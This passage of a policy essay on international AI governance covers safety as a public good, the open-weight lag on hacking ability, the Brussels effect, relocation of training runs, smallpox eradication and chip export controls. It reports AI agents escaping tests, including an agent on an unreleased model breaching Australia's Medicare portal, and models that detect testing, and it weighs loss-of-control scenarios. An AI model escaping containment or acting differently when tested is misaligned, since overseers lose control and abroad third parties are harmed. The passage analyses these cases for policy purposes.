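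Safety work can be hard to separate from capability work, a problem Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". They think tests, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms are easy to separate. Improving a model's reliability is harder to separate, because a reliable model is also a better product. They add that companies can exploit the overlap by describing ordinary product improvements as safety work.

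A government that leads in AI has several reasons to be cautious about sharing. Bucknall and colleagues point out that joint research could help a rival catch up, or could advance dangerous abilities for everyone. It could also expose secrets, since testing whether a model can help somebody build a nuclear weapon requires knowing a good deal about building one. A rival could also plant a hidden weakness in software the two sides develop together. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that shared protocols and ways of verifying what the other side is doing with AI may be the most suitable subjects for cooperation.

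Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both sides gained from avoiding an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. A shutdown mechanism for AI might meet the same conditions, but a method for making an AI agent more dependable probably would not.

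Academics have been less guarded about cooperating. In 2017, China overtook the United Kingdom as the most common foreign partner of American authors on AI safety papers, and it remained so through 2022, the last year for which Bucknall and colleagues have complete data. Most American papers in the field, though, have no foreign co-author.

Open sharing can also backfire if it leads developers to do more of the dangerous activity. Suppose a new safety technique cuts the chance of catastrophe in each training run by 20%, but makes models so much more useful that developers carry out 30% more runs. With these invented figures, the total risk rises by about 4%, because 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. The technique would still be worth having for any developer who didn't respond by carrying out more runs.

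### Defensive tools for a few

Some of AI's defensive benefits are excludable (their owner can shut people out), so they are not public goods. A model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner repair them or help an intruder get in, so developers have limited who can use their strongest hacking models. In 2026, CyberMaterial reported that OpenAI had made an improved cyber version of GPT-5.5 available to only about 30 partners, with plans to admit more. The improved version scored 39.5% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working exploits, compared with about 26% for the preview that selected defenders had received earlier.

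Economists call this a club good because one member's use doesn't reduce another's, but the owner decides who joins. Some of the benefit still reaches outsiders. If one of the 30 partners finds a flaw in a popular web browser and the browser's maker publishes a correction, everyone who installs the update is safer, in lax countries as well as strict ones. But a flaw in a system that only one organisation runs will remain until somebody examines that system. The Medicare portal was roughly this kind of system.

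Opening the model to all defenders would solve this problem but risk giving attackers access too, because a developer can't reliably tell the two apart. The developer also decides who counts as a trusted defender, perhaps after talking to its own government. A country with no influence over either has to wait for access.

### Can defence make up for a lax country?

If one country won't adopt AI safety measures, others may still be able to protect themselves from the results. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue for this approach in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They favor resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, over attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands.

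Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safeguards inside a model have limits. A criminal who wants to deceive a company's employees can ask a model for a persuasive email without explaining why, and a marketing department might make the same request. The model can't tell them apart, so it can't refuse the criminal without also refusing honest users. They therefore want the main defences, such as email filters and browser protections, to be where attacks arrive. Against biological weapons, they would rely on controls over materials and equipment.

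They also expect AI to favour defenders in computer security, because defenders can find and fix flaws in their own systems before anyone attacks. They think restricting AI to a few companies could weaken security. If thousands of products depend on one model, a single flaw exposes all of them, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the laxest jurisdiction matters much less, since each country can protect itself, like Brooks's landowner building his own wall. They add that a country with careless rules will suffer most of the resulting accidents itself, as with nuclear power stations, so countries have no strong reason to compete by lowering standards. Their claim covers accidents from the use of AI and excludes military systems and cyberattacks on foreign countries. The Medicare breach doesn't fit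 either category well. It was an accident, but the harm occurred abroad, and it happened while the developer was evaluating a model, a stage Narayanan and Kapoor discuss less than use.

Resilience can have weak links too. Bengio and colleagues recall that New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights remained delayed because damaged roads and railways kept airline staff from getting to work. Biological defences have a similar problem across borders. Companies that make DNA to order can check each request for dangerous sequences, but a buyer refused by one company can try another in a country that requires no checks, and a disease made there would spread to other countries. In that case, relying on resilience replaces a weakest-link problem in AI rules with one in laboratory supplies. The supply problem may be easier to solve, since a government can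 inspect a parcel of DNA more easily than a downloaded file.

There is little evidence that resilience measures work against AI-related harm. Bengio and colleagues find that some measures, such as plans for responding to cyberattacks, are fairly mature, but that few have been properly tested against such harm. Funding is also small. One UK AISI programme for protecting society's systems awards up to £4 million in total, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. Bengio and colleagues attribute the shortage partly to free riding, since the benefits of resilience are spread so widely that no single party has enough reason to pay for it.

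Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that some of the policies they favour, including the release of open models and competition among several regulators, could make a superintelligence harder to control if anyone ever built one. They think governments should pursue these policies cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can recall an open model, so their advice is safest for measures that a government can reverse and for those that help however AI turns out, such as better security for hospitals and power grids.

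### How long is the defenders' head start?

Defences take time to build, and defenders have only until an open-weight model matches the closed model that first gained a dangerous ability. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by four months overall. UK AISI, using outside data, has estimated four to eight months.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) directly measures the hacking ability of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, against that of earlier closed models. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks. The easiest tasks suited a person with technical training but little knowledge of security, and the hardest called for ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched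 a closed model released five months before it.

UK AISI also tested models on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A full attack on the network takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been the best of its time. Based on both kinds of test, UK AISI estimates that the leading open-weight models lag closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

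The lag could be shorter than this in practice because the testers did not tune the open-weight models for best performance, as a determined attacker might. It could also be longer, because closed models made an unusually large jump in April 2026 and UK AISI says it can't predict from its results how soon open-weight models will repeat it. Kimi K3, released after the two models in the study, beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at developing exploits.

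Price matters as well as ability. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who could manage with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the weakest of these models, could make about 70 attempts for the price of one with a closed model.

Whether a few months are enough depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose the owners of vulnerable systems begin repairs when a closed model first gains a dangerous ability, and each month they repair a fixed share of the systems still at risk. The table uses invented repair rates to show how many systems remain vulnerable when an open-weight model catches up.

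| Share repaired each month | Still vulnerable after 4 months | After 7 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24% | 8% | 3% |
| 5% | 81% | 70% | 60% |

Quick defenders lose a lot when the head start shrinks from ten months to four. Slow defenders are exposed either way, and would gain more from faster repairs than from a longer head start.

The head start also assumes that attackers can't use closed models in the meantime, but one group used Claude, a closed model, for espionage. Against such attackers, defenders have a head start only from the developer's own tests until the model's release.

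### Which dangers leave time to prepare?

A head start helps most when defenders know what to repair and can finish before attackers are ready. Many software flaws meet both conditions, but biological dangers meet them only in part. Four months might be enough for DNA suppliers to tighten their checks, but probably not for a government to develop and stockpile a new vaccine. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that suggests attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

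Loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, is a harder case. If the danger grows with capability, it will probably appear first in the most advanced model, when the head start is only beginning. The Medicare breach involved an unreleased model, so Australia had no time to prepare with an equally capable one. A long lag between closed and open-weight models would not have helped.

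Defenders would also have to know that the danger exists. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Defenders who use the new model to detect problems may be relying on the system that is causing them.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree, because they regard catastrophic loss of control as speculative. They expect companies to give a system important powers only after it has performed well in less important work. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. They also think the defences that stop human attackers will stop a misbehaving system. The Hugging Face breach partly supports them, since Hugging Face's security team did stop OpenAI's agents. But nobody had given the Medicare agent important powers, and its research was the kind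 of minor task on which they expect a system to prove itself. Good behaviour in minor tasks is also weak evidence about a system that can tell when people are testing it.

A head start might still help against the second system to escape control. If a leading developer found that models above a certain level of capability were uncontrollable, and contained its own in time, less advanced developers would have some months' warning. The warning would help only if they believed it and acted on it, so the benefit again depends on adoption. A stronger model that remained under control might also help contain a weaker one that had escaped, but only if its developer had already solved the control problem for the most capable models yet built.

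## Do strict rules spread abroad or push development elsewhere?

A jurisdiction that tightens its AI rules can make other countries safer or less safe. Developers may apply the strict rules everywhere, which makes laxer countries safer too. Or they may move their work to a laxer country and take fewer precautions there than they did before the rules changed.

### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the first response the Brussels effect, after the city where the European Union (EU) has its main institutions. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) summarises her argument that companies often adopt European rules even where those rules have no legal force, because the EU market is so valuable. The article argues that this should not be read as approval of European values. The distinction matters because a company that complies only to sell in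 the EU will stop if compliance costs more than the market is worth to it.

The company first decides whether the strict market is worth the cost of building a compliant product. If so, it then chooses between selling that product everywhere and keeping a second, non-compliant version for other countries. The Brussels effect occurs when selling only the compliant version is more profitable than selling both.

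Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied this reasoning to the EU's AI Act while it was still a proposal. They argued that a second version of an AI product can be expensive because some requirements affect choices developers make early on, which leaves the company maintaining two sets of software. However, compliance may make a product slower or less capable, and customers outside the EU can buy a rival's product instead.

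Suppose a developer earns €400 million a year outside the EU (all figures are invented). Making a compliant model costs €30 million a year, and maintaining a second version costs another €20 million. Compliance also makes the model slightly worse, which lowers earnings wherever the developer sells the compliant version.

| EU earnings before compliance | Earnings lost through compliance | Profit with one compliant version | Profit with two versions | Profit if it leaves the EU |
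|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | 2% | €460 million | €448 million | €400 million |
| €100 million | 10% | €420 million | €440 million | €400 million |
| €30 million | 2% | €391 million | €379 million | €400 million |

Only the first row produces a Brussels effect. In the second, Europeans get a safer version than everyone else. In the third, the strict market is too small to justify the effort of complying. A country such as the United Kingdom may be closer to the third row than the EU is. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) says that the UK lacks the EU's power to shape markets.

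Siegmann and Anderljung identify other conditions that favour selling one version of a product worldwide. Customers abroad may treat compliance as a sign of quality, as buyers in Australia and New Zealand do with the EU's CE safety mark. If a few large companies dominate a market, they can all adopt the strict standard without losing customers to each other. Google and Facebook, for example, applied an EU code on online hate speech worldwide.

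They forecast a Brussels effect for parts of the AI Act, most confidently for some products the law calls "high-risk", such as medical devices. They were less sure about the general-purpose models on which other products are built. They also expected other governments to copy some of the rules, China more readily than the United States.

### Who signed the European code

The general-purpose part of the forecast can now be compared with events. In July 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a voluntary code that developers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the code's three chapters as transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is relevant only to the few developers with the most advanced models.

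Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. The Commission's list in September 2026 named 21 signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. No Chinese developer was on the list. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. According to TechInformed, xAI criticised the rest of the code as "overreach", and Meta, which refused to sign any of it, called the code too restrictive.

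Refusing to sign the code doesn't exempt a company from the law. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, a law firm's guide, explains that companies outside the code must prove their compliance in other ways, and that the Commission has said it will check them more strictly. Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika* reports that Meta later signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, so it objected to particular demands rather than to European codes in general.

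The safety chapter matters most for catastrophic risk, and most of the leading American developers have accepted it. The absence of Chinese developers is a larger gap than one would expect from their number, because they publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

### What changed outside Europe

Signatures show what companies promised the EU, but it is much harder to tell what those companies changed elsewhere. Some safety work, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or guarding its weights against theft, benefits other countries whether or not the developer intends it.

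Other protections are easy to confine to one market. A developer can release a model earlier, or with looser filters, in countries that don't require the tests. Contract terms are even easier to vary by country. Bambridge (2026), in *Meta's UK rollout for its Muse AI agent*, compared the agent's terms in the United Kingdom and the United States and found that Meta accepts responsibility for more of its mistakes in the United Kingdom.

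Even where worldwide practice matches the code, the code may not be the cause. Anthropic and OpenAI each published a framework for managing severe risks in 2023, well before the EU asked for one. The code may have made it harder for them to abandon these commitments, which would be valuable but difficult to observe.

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found only faint traces of the AI Act in developers' documents. Only Mistral AI, a European company, cited the Act, and it did so in a supplementary document. By contrast, developers still used the terminology of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that is the standard example of the Brussels effect. But the comparison favours the GDPR, which is much older and deals directly with privacy.

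*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) searched Hugging Face and found that explicit references to the Act were rare there too. Most were about who was responsible for complying, and few explained how anyone had complied. Some developers wrote that the Act didn't apply to their model. The study counted only explicit mentions, so it would miss a developer that improved its safety testing without naming the law.

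The evidence so far for a Brussels effect in frontier AI safety is weak, though most of it comes from documents that would reveal little about safety practice. Siegmann and Anderljung's most confident forecast has not yet been properly tested, because the EU has postponed many of its requirements for high-risk products. One postponed requirement, to assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights, applies only from December 2027, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

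### How the Commission has used its powers

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

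Exclusion from the EU market can be a stronger threat than a fine. Suppose a company has worldwide sales of €20 billion, a fifth of them in the EU (these figures are also invented). The largest fine would be €600 million, while losing the EU market would cost the company €4 billion in sales every year.

In late August, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, began by sending two sets of formal requests for information, described in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety and security, including outside testing of models and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Some recipients were Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which also notes that a request does not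 imply that a company has broken the law.

In early November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many times their agents had escaped from tests and which of those incidents had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters that both companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies don't always know what their own agents are doing.

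Virkkunen said that formal investigations could follow. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament asked for stronger measures, including evaluations, fines and the removal of models from the market where necessary. A developer deciding how seriously to take the AI Act will watch whether the Commission uses these powers. If it never does, ignoring the rules will cost less than complying or leaving the market, and developers will lose the incentive to comply that the Brussels effect depends on.

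### When relocation makes a rule backfire

Strict rules can instead cause relocation, in which developers move their work to a laxer jurisdiction. As an invented example, suppose a jurisdiction hosts ten training runs a year, each with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. A new rule halves the risk to 1% for each run that stays, but a run that moves to a laxer jurisdiction carries a 4% risk.

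| Runs that move | Sum of the ten risks | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No rule, none move | 20% | 18.3% |
| Rule, none move | 10% | 9.6% |
| Rule, three move | 19% | 17.5% |
| Rule, four move | 22% | 20.0% |
| Rule, all ten move | 40% | 33.5% |

The rule saves one percentage point on each run that stays and adds two on each run that leaves. It therefore backfires if more than a third of the runs move. In general, if q is the risk of a run before the rule, s the risk under the rule and l the risk in the laxer place, the break-even share is:

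(q − s)/(l − s)

The result depends heavily on l. If l is 10%, the rule backfires once more than a ninth of the runs move. If l is 2%, as it was before the rule, relocation can't make the world less safe than it was, however many runs move. That might well be the case for a developer that moved with its own staff and methods. For the rule to backfire, something has to get worse after the move, such as the quality of the staff, the security of the site or the developer's willingness to take precautions that nobody requires.

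The more effective a rule is, the more runs can relocate before it does more harm than good. If a rule eliminated the risk of every run that stayed, half the runs could leave before it reached that point. But such a rule would probably cost more to comply with, which would give developers more reason to leave.

The Brussels effect can offset some of the damage from relocation. If a run already taking place in the laxer jurisdiction adopts the strict standard, its risk falls from 4% to 1%. That three-point drop cancels the increase caused by one run moving from the strict jurisdiction to the laxer one.

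### Warnings, moves and withheld products

Much of the argument about relocation relies on warnings. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, say that overly restrictive rules risk driving AI development to jurisdictions with less oversight, but they offer no evidence that this has happened. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes a similar warning from OpenAI to the US government about "regulatory arbitrage", meaning that development would go wherever oversight was weakest. OpenAI also told the British government that developers choose where to train models based partly on how clear the rules are, how easy they are to comply with, and how much infrastructure costs.

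Companies have an interest in making such predictions. In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply. OpenAI later signed the code of practice. The threat may have been a bargaining position, or the final law may have been easier to comply with than the draft he was criticising.

Abiri also cites a survey in which 43% of British company founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. AI rules can hardly be the main reason, because the United Kingdom had not regulated frontier development. The survey's sponsor, Tech Nation, pointed to shortages of specialist staff and of capital for growing companies.

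Founders who consider moving may not do so, and actual relocation is hard to identify. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that the cost of the AI Act was more likely to affect where manufacturers built new factories than to make them move existing ones. If laboratories behave the same way, a company that builds a data centre in Texas instead of Bavaria won't be counted as having left. Its choice of Texas also wouldn't show that rules were the reason, since electricity and land may have been cheaper there.

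The location of computing power doesn't show whether strict rules push development elsewhere. The United States already had most of it before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. Companies had known since 2021 that some European AI law was coming, so that expectation may have contributed to the US lead, but the law itself cannot explain a lead that mostly predates it.

Cases of companies withholding products are easier to find. Google opened its chatbot Bard to most of the world in May 2023 but to the EU only in July. In 2024, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal model, which handles images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Both disputes were mainly about personal data rather than catastrophic risk. Strict rules can also delay domestic products. According to Abiri, China's compulsory security assessment delayed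 the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot by about six months.

Keeping a product out of a market doesn't move any training runs elsewhere, so the rule doesn't backfire as it does when development relocates. It mainly hurts customers in the strict market, who wait or go without. But it also weakens the Brussels effect, because a company that doesn't sell a model in the EU has much less reason to build it to European standards.

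### Does regulation slow developers down?

Abiri argues that countries can keep both safety rules and their AI industries, because good rules need not slow developers much and any lead a country gained by dropping them would soon disappear. On a popular ranking in which people compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025.

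Abiri's evidence that rules need not slow companies comes mostly from other industries. After a 1992 reform introduced user fees for American drug reviews, and after later changes, the median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. In Britain, the financial regulator's "sandbox", which lets companies test new products under supervision, cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. Abiri also cites Bradford, who attributes Europe's lag in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets.

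He concedes that badly designed rules do harm. American banking reforms after the 2008 financial crisis raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks bore a disproportionate share. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the AI Act to be hardest on smaller companies too, because large ones already have compliance departments.

Little of Abiri's evidence bears directly on where companies locate. American drug rules apply to any medicine sold in the United States, so a manufacturer can't escape them by moving its laboratory. Companies volunteer for a sandbox because they expect to benefit. He presents a survey of investors as early evidence about AI regulation, but its questions were about digital assets. His point about short-lived leads can also support the view that strict rules push development elsewhere, because a developer that wants to leave has more places to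 go if several countries can reach the frontier within months of each other.

Abiri is still more convincing about Europe's past, because Bradford's explanation fits a lag that began long before the AI Act. But he has not shown that developers would stay under a much stricter rule, such as a ban on the largest training runs. Siegmann and Anderljung thought even the AI Act would probably drive research out of the EU if it regulated research and development directly, whether or not a product reached the market.

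### Rules on selling and rules on building

Whether strict rules are more likely to spread abroad or push development elsewhere depends on whether they regulate market access or the place of development. A market-access rule applies to anyone who sells or offers a system in a jurisdiction, wherever it was built, while a place-of-development rule applies to development work done within the jurisdiction.

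| Rule | What brings a developer under it | Does moving the training escape it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Placing a model on the EU market, free or for payment | No, unless the developer also gives up the EU |
| EU ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people | Offering or using the system in the EU | No |
| Chinese rules for generative AI | Offering a product to the public in China | No |
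| A licence for large training runs (hypothetical) | Training a model in the territory | Yes |
| Limits on a laboratory's use of its own unreleased systems (hypothetical) | Running the systems in the territory | Yes |

The AI Act is mainly a market-access law. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) notes that companies outside the EU must comply if their systems' output affects people inside it. The ban on fake nudes, which began on 2 December 2026, is a clear example. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta on the first day whether apps that make such images were available through their services.

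In the example with ten training runs, the world is worse off if four of them move to escape a rule that covers only models developed in the strict jurisdiction. If the rule instead covers every model sold there, and three of those four developers still want to sell there, their runs must meet the 1% standard wherever they take place. That leaves only one run at 4%, so the ten risks sum to 13% instead of 22%.

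Market-access rules are therefore less vulnerable to relocation, but they fit catastrophic risk badly because a system can do harm before anyone sells it. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal ran on an unreleased model. Mehta (2026) observes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that product rules mostly take effect when a company releases something. The AI Act imposes some duties during the development of the most powerful general-purpose models, but systems that a company builds purely for its own use remain largely outside any formal regime. A laboratory could keep its most dangerous system for its own research without relocating or breaking a rule.

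A place-of-development rule can cover that laboratory, but how easily the laboratory can avoid the rule depends on where else it could work. Most AI computing power is in the United States, so an American rule on training would be harder to avoid than the same rule in France, at least until other countries built enough capacity.

A jurisdiction with few laboratories can try to combine the two kinds of rule by making safe development a condition of sale. It could refuse any model whose developer had not contained its tests properly, wherever they took place, but it would then need to know what happened in foreign laboratories. The open letter that Uuk describes criticises the AI Act for basing its most demanding duties on developers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

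This approach also puts little pressure on a developer that doesn't need the market. The AI Act's exemptions for open-source models don't extend to the most powerful ones, so a foreign company that offers such a model to Europeans for free still has legal duties. But if the company earns nothing in Europe, the EU can't threaten its sales there, and Europeans may already have downloaded the weights.

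## How can the laxest jurisdictions be brought up to a common standard?

A jurisdiction may have weak AI rules because it can't enforce better ones, or because its government doesn't want them. The two cases look the same in Varian's model, but they need different remedies. Foreign inspectors could greatly improve enforcement in a country that lacks the staff, but would do little in one that could have hired its own inspectors and chose not to.

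### Smallpox and the countries that needed help

When the world set out to eradicate smallpox, the disease was killing over a million people a year, almost all of them in poor countries. Rich countries also stood to gain because, as the commentary in Resources explains, the vaccine was costly and dangerous, and nobody would need it once the disease was gone.

Some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate smallpox by themselves, so eradication depended on help from others. In theory that help should have come readily, because the return was so large. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) puts the world's benefits from eradication at more than 400 times the costs, and Barrett's earlier paper, *Global Disease Eradication*, put the ratio at about 90 to 1.

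The smallpox eradication campaign was always short of money. It cost about $23 million a year from 1967 to 1979, according to the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington. The countries where smallpox was endemic paid $200 million, two-thirds of the total, and international donors gave $98 million. The members of the World Health Organization (WHO) approved the first budget, $50,000 for each country that needed a programme, by only two votes. For seven years, donors gave less than $200,000 a year in cash. Earlier failures, especially with malaria, had made governments wary, but Barrett notes that contributions stayed small even after the campaign had shown that eradication was feasible.

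*Smallpox and Global Governance*, an article in Global Policy Journal, reports two reasons Barrett gives for this. Each rich country expected it could hold back while another paid, and no strong lobby pressed governments to contribute. The article treats the episode as a warning for problems where countries' interests are less aligned.

Barrett's earlier paper also shows why money may not be enough. A disease dies out in a country once the vaccinated share of the population reaches 1 − 1/R₀, where R₀ is the number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. For polio, R₀ is about 6, so the share is about 83%. The world eradicates the disease only if the country with the lowest vaccination rate reaches that share.

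Below that level, however, a country has less reason to vaccinate its own people when its neighbours vaccinate more of theirs, because fewer infections cross the border. The last country with the disease may therefore have the least to gain from eliminating it, although global eradication depends on its decision. In Barrett's model, this country sometimes refuses even when eradication would benefit the world, so countries may need a way to enforce their agreement as well as reach it.

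AI could have a last-country problem for a different reason. If every other country stops building dangerous systems, the one that continues has no competition in building the most powerful AI.

### Why polio has taken longer

In 1988, WHO members resolved to eradicate polio by 2000. They missed that date by decades, and the wild virus has persisted in the border region of Afghanistan and Pakistan, where fighting and distrust have often kept vaccinators away.

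Smallpox was also easier for health workers to find than polio. It produced an unmistakable rash, so a team could isolate the patient and vaccinate everyone nearby. Health workers contained the last endemic case this way, in Somalia in 1977. Most people who catch polio have no symptoms, so the virus can travel a long way before it paralyses anyone. The oral polio vaccine also contains live virus, which occasionally mutates and starts an outbreak where few people are immune. A country that keeps using it can endanger others that have stopped vaccinating.

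AI is closer to polio in this respect, because a data centre training a dangerous model may look from the outside like one doing ordinary commercial work.

A country can also lose the ability to meet a standard. The commentary in Resources expresses doubt that the world could have eradicated smallpox if it had still needed to after Somalia's government fell in 1991.

### Where the parallel with AI fails

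Smallpox persisted longest in poor countries, but frontier AI development takes place mostly in two rich and capable ones, the United States and China, and neither needs a donor to pay for safety tests. Chatham House, a research institute in London, reports private AI investment of $110 billion in the United States and expected investment of $98 billion in China in 2025.

Nobody wanted to keep smallpox, but a government that restrains its AI developers gives up income and perhaps military advantage. A payment would have to cover that loss, and no plausible sum would be enough if its leaders believe that the first superintelligence will put its owner permanently ahead of every rival. Eradicating smallpox also ended the expense of vaccination, whereas rules on AI have to hold for as long as anybody is able to build a dangerous system.

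Aid still has some use, because countries that rent out data centres to foreign developers may have nobody who can inspect those data centres, and training inspectors is cheap compared with building the facilities. Rich countries have some of this problem too. Chatham House says that regulators generally lack the computing power and technical expertise to evaluate frontier models themselves. A government that wants a higher standard may therefore be unable to tell whether its own developers meet it.

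### Agreements between unequal countries

An agreement that relies on payments lasts only if no member would do better by leaving. Caparrós and Finus (2020) find in *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-Link Technology* that identical countries don't need an agreement because they can reach the best level of the public good separately. Countries that differ do need one, but it achieves nothing without payments. With payments, their differences can help hold the agreement together.

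For example, if the invented jurisdictions A, B and C all cooperate, they reach 78% safety and a combined payoff of 1.36, which they can divide by paying one another. The table shows what each would get by leaving while the other two kept cooperating.

| Who leaves | Safety afterwards | Payoff of the one that left |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.64 |
| B | 72.5% | 0.60 |
| C | 50% | 0.15 |

To keep all three, the agreement would have to give each at least what it would get by leaving. Those payoffs add up to 1.39, but there is only 1.36 to share, so no division works. A likely result is that B leaves and A alone pays C to do more. C can't free ride, because its departure returns everyone to 50%. The agreement fails because A and B could each let the other pay, as the smallpox donors did.

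If a second jurisdiction with the same high costs as C replaces B, all three can agree on 65% safety and divide the payments so that everyone stays. If A left, the other two would have no reason to go beyond 50%, so A gains nothing by leaving. The other two gain nothing by leaving either. This fits Caparrós and Finus's general result that agreements tend to be stable when a few countries would do far more than the rest on their own. They add that such agreements tend to achieve less. In the example, the stable agreement raises the combined payoff by 0.08, while the unstable one would have raised it by 0.31.

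The result applies more to aid for small countries than to payments between the United States and China, since neither has much need for the other's money. Either of them could pay a third country to improve its oversight, but each might wait for the other to do so.

### Controlling the supply of chips

A government that can't persuade another country to be careful may still be able to limit what that country builds. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, and only a few companies can make them. The United States has restricted sales of its best chips to China since October 2022.

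But developers can use chips without owning them. Chinese companies have increasingly rented computing power from data centres in South-East Asia. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh also reports an unproven claim, made by a former OpenAI researcher on social media, that four Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China.

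On 16 November 2026, the US Department of Commerce issued a rule to close this gap. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-owned company more computing power than roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips provide. The rule also covers chips already in place, so a data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer needs a new authorisation. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too.

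Enforcement depends on how well exporters and data centres know their customers. An exporter must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers, and treat the data centre's refusal to provide this information as a warning sign. A Chinese company could respond by renting through several intermediaries, or by spreading its work across unconnected sites that each stay below the limit.

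China can also make its own chips. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies may buy under licence, but US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that they had ordered few while building up domestic supply. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports his view that China is probably many years behind. Once it catches up, American controls will lose most of their effect.

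Even a control that nobody could evade would limit the amount of dangerous work without making developers more careful. In the earlier formula for training runs, it lowers m, the number of runs, but not q, the risk of each run. It could even raise q if developers with few chips save them for training and skimp on safety tests. The American controls also give China no reason to regulate its developers more strictly, because doing so would not restore its access to the best chips.

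### Market access for certified countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes making trade conditional on how well a country oversees its AI developers. A new international organisation would examine this oversight and certify the country, rather than individual companies or models. Members would refuse to import goods that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. A lax country could regain access to both the export markets and the chips by improving its oversight.

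Aviation is one proposed model. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines. It has little power to punish anyone, but its members can deny foreign airlines access to their airports. If the United States finds that a country's supervision falls short of these standards, that country's airlines may not add new flights to American cities.

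Officials can stop an aircraft when it lands, but they may not be able to detect that AI contributed to a product. A customs officer can't tell, for example, whether an engineer designed a pump with the help of a model from an uncertified country. The plan also works best against countries that need the members' markets. If the United States stayed out, members would have to give up American software and cloud services or exempt them, and exempting the country with the most AI computing power would defeat the plan's purpose.

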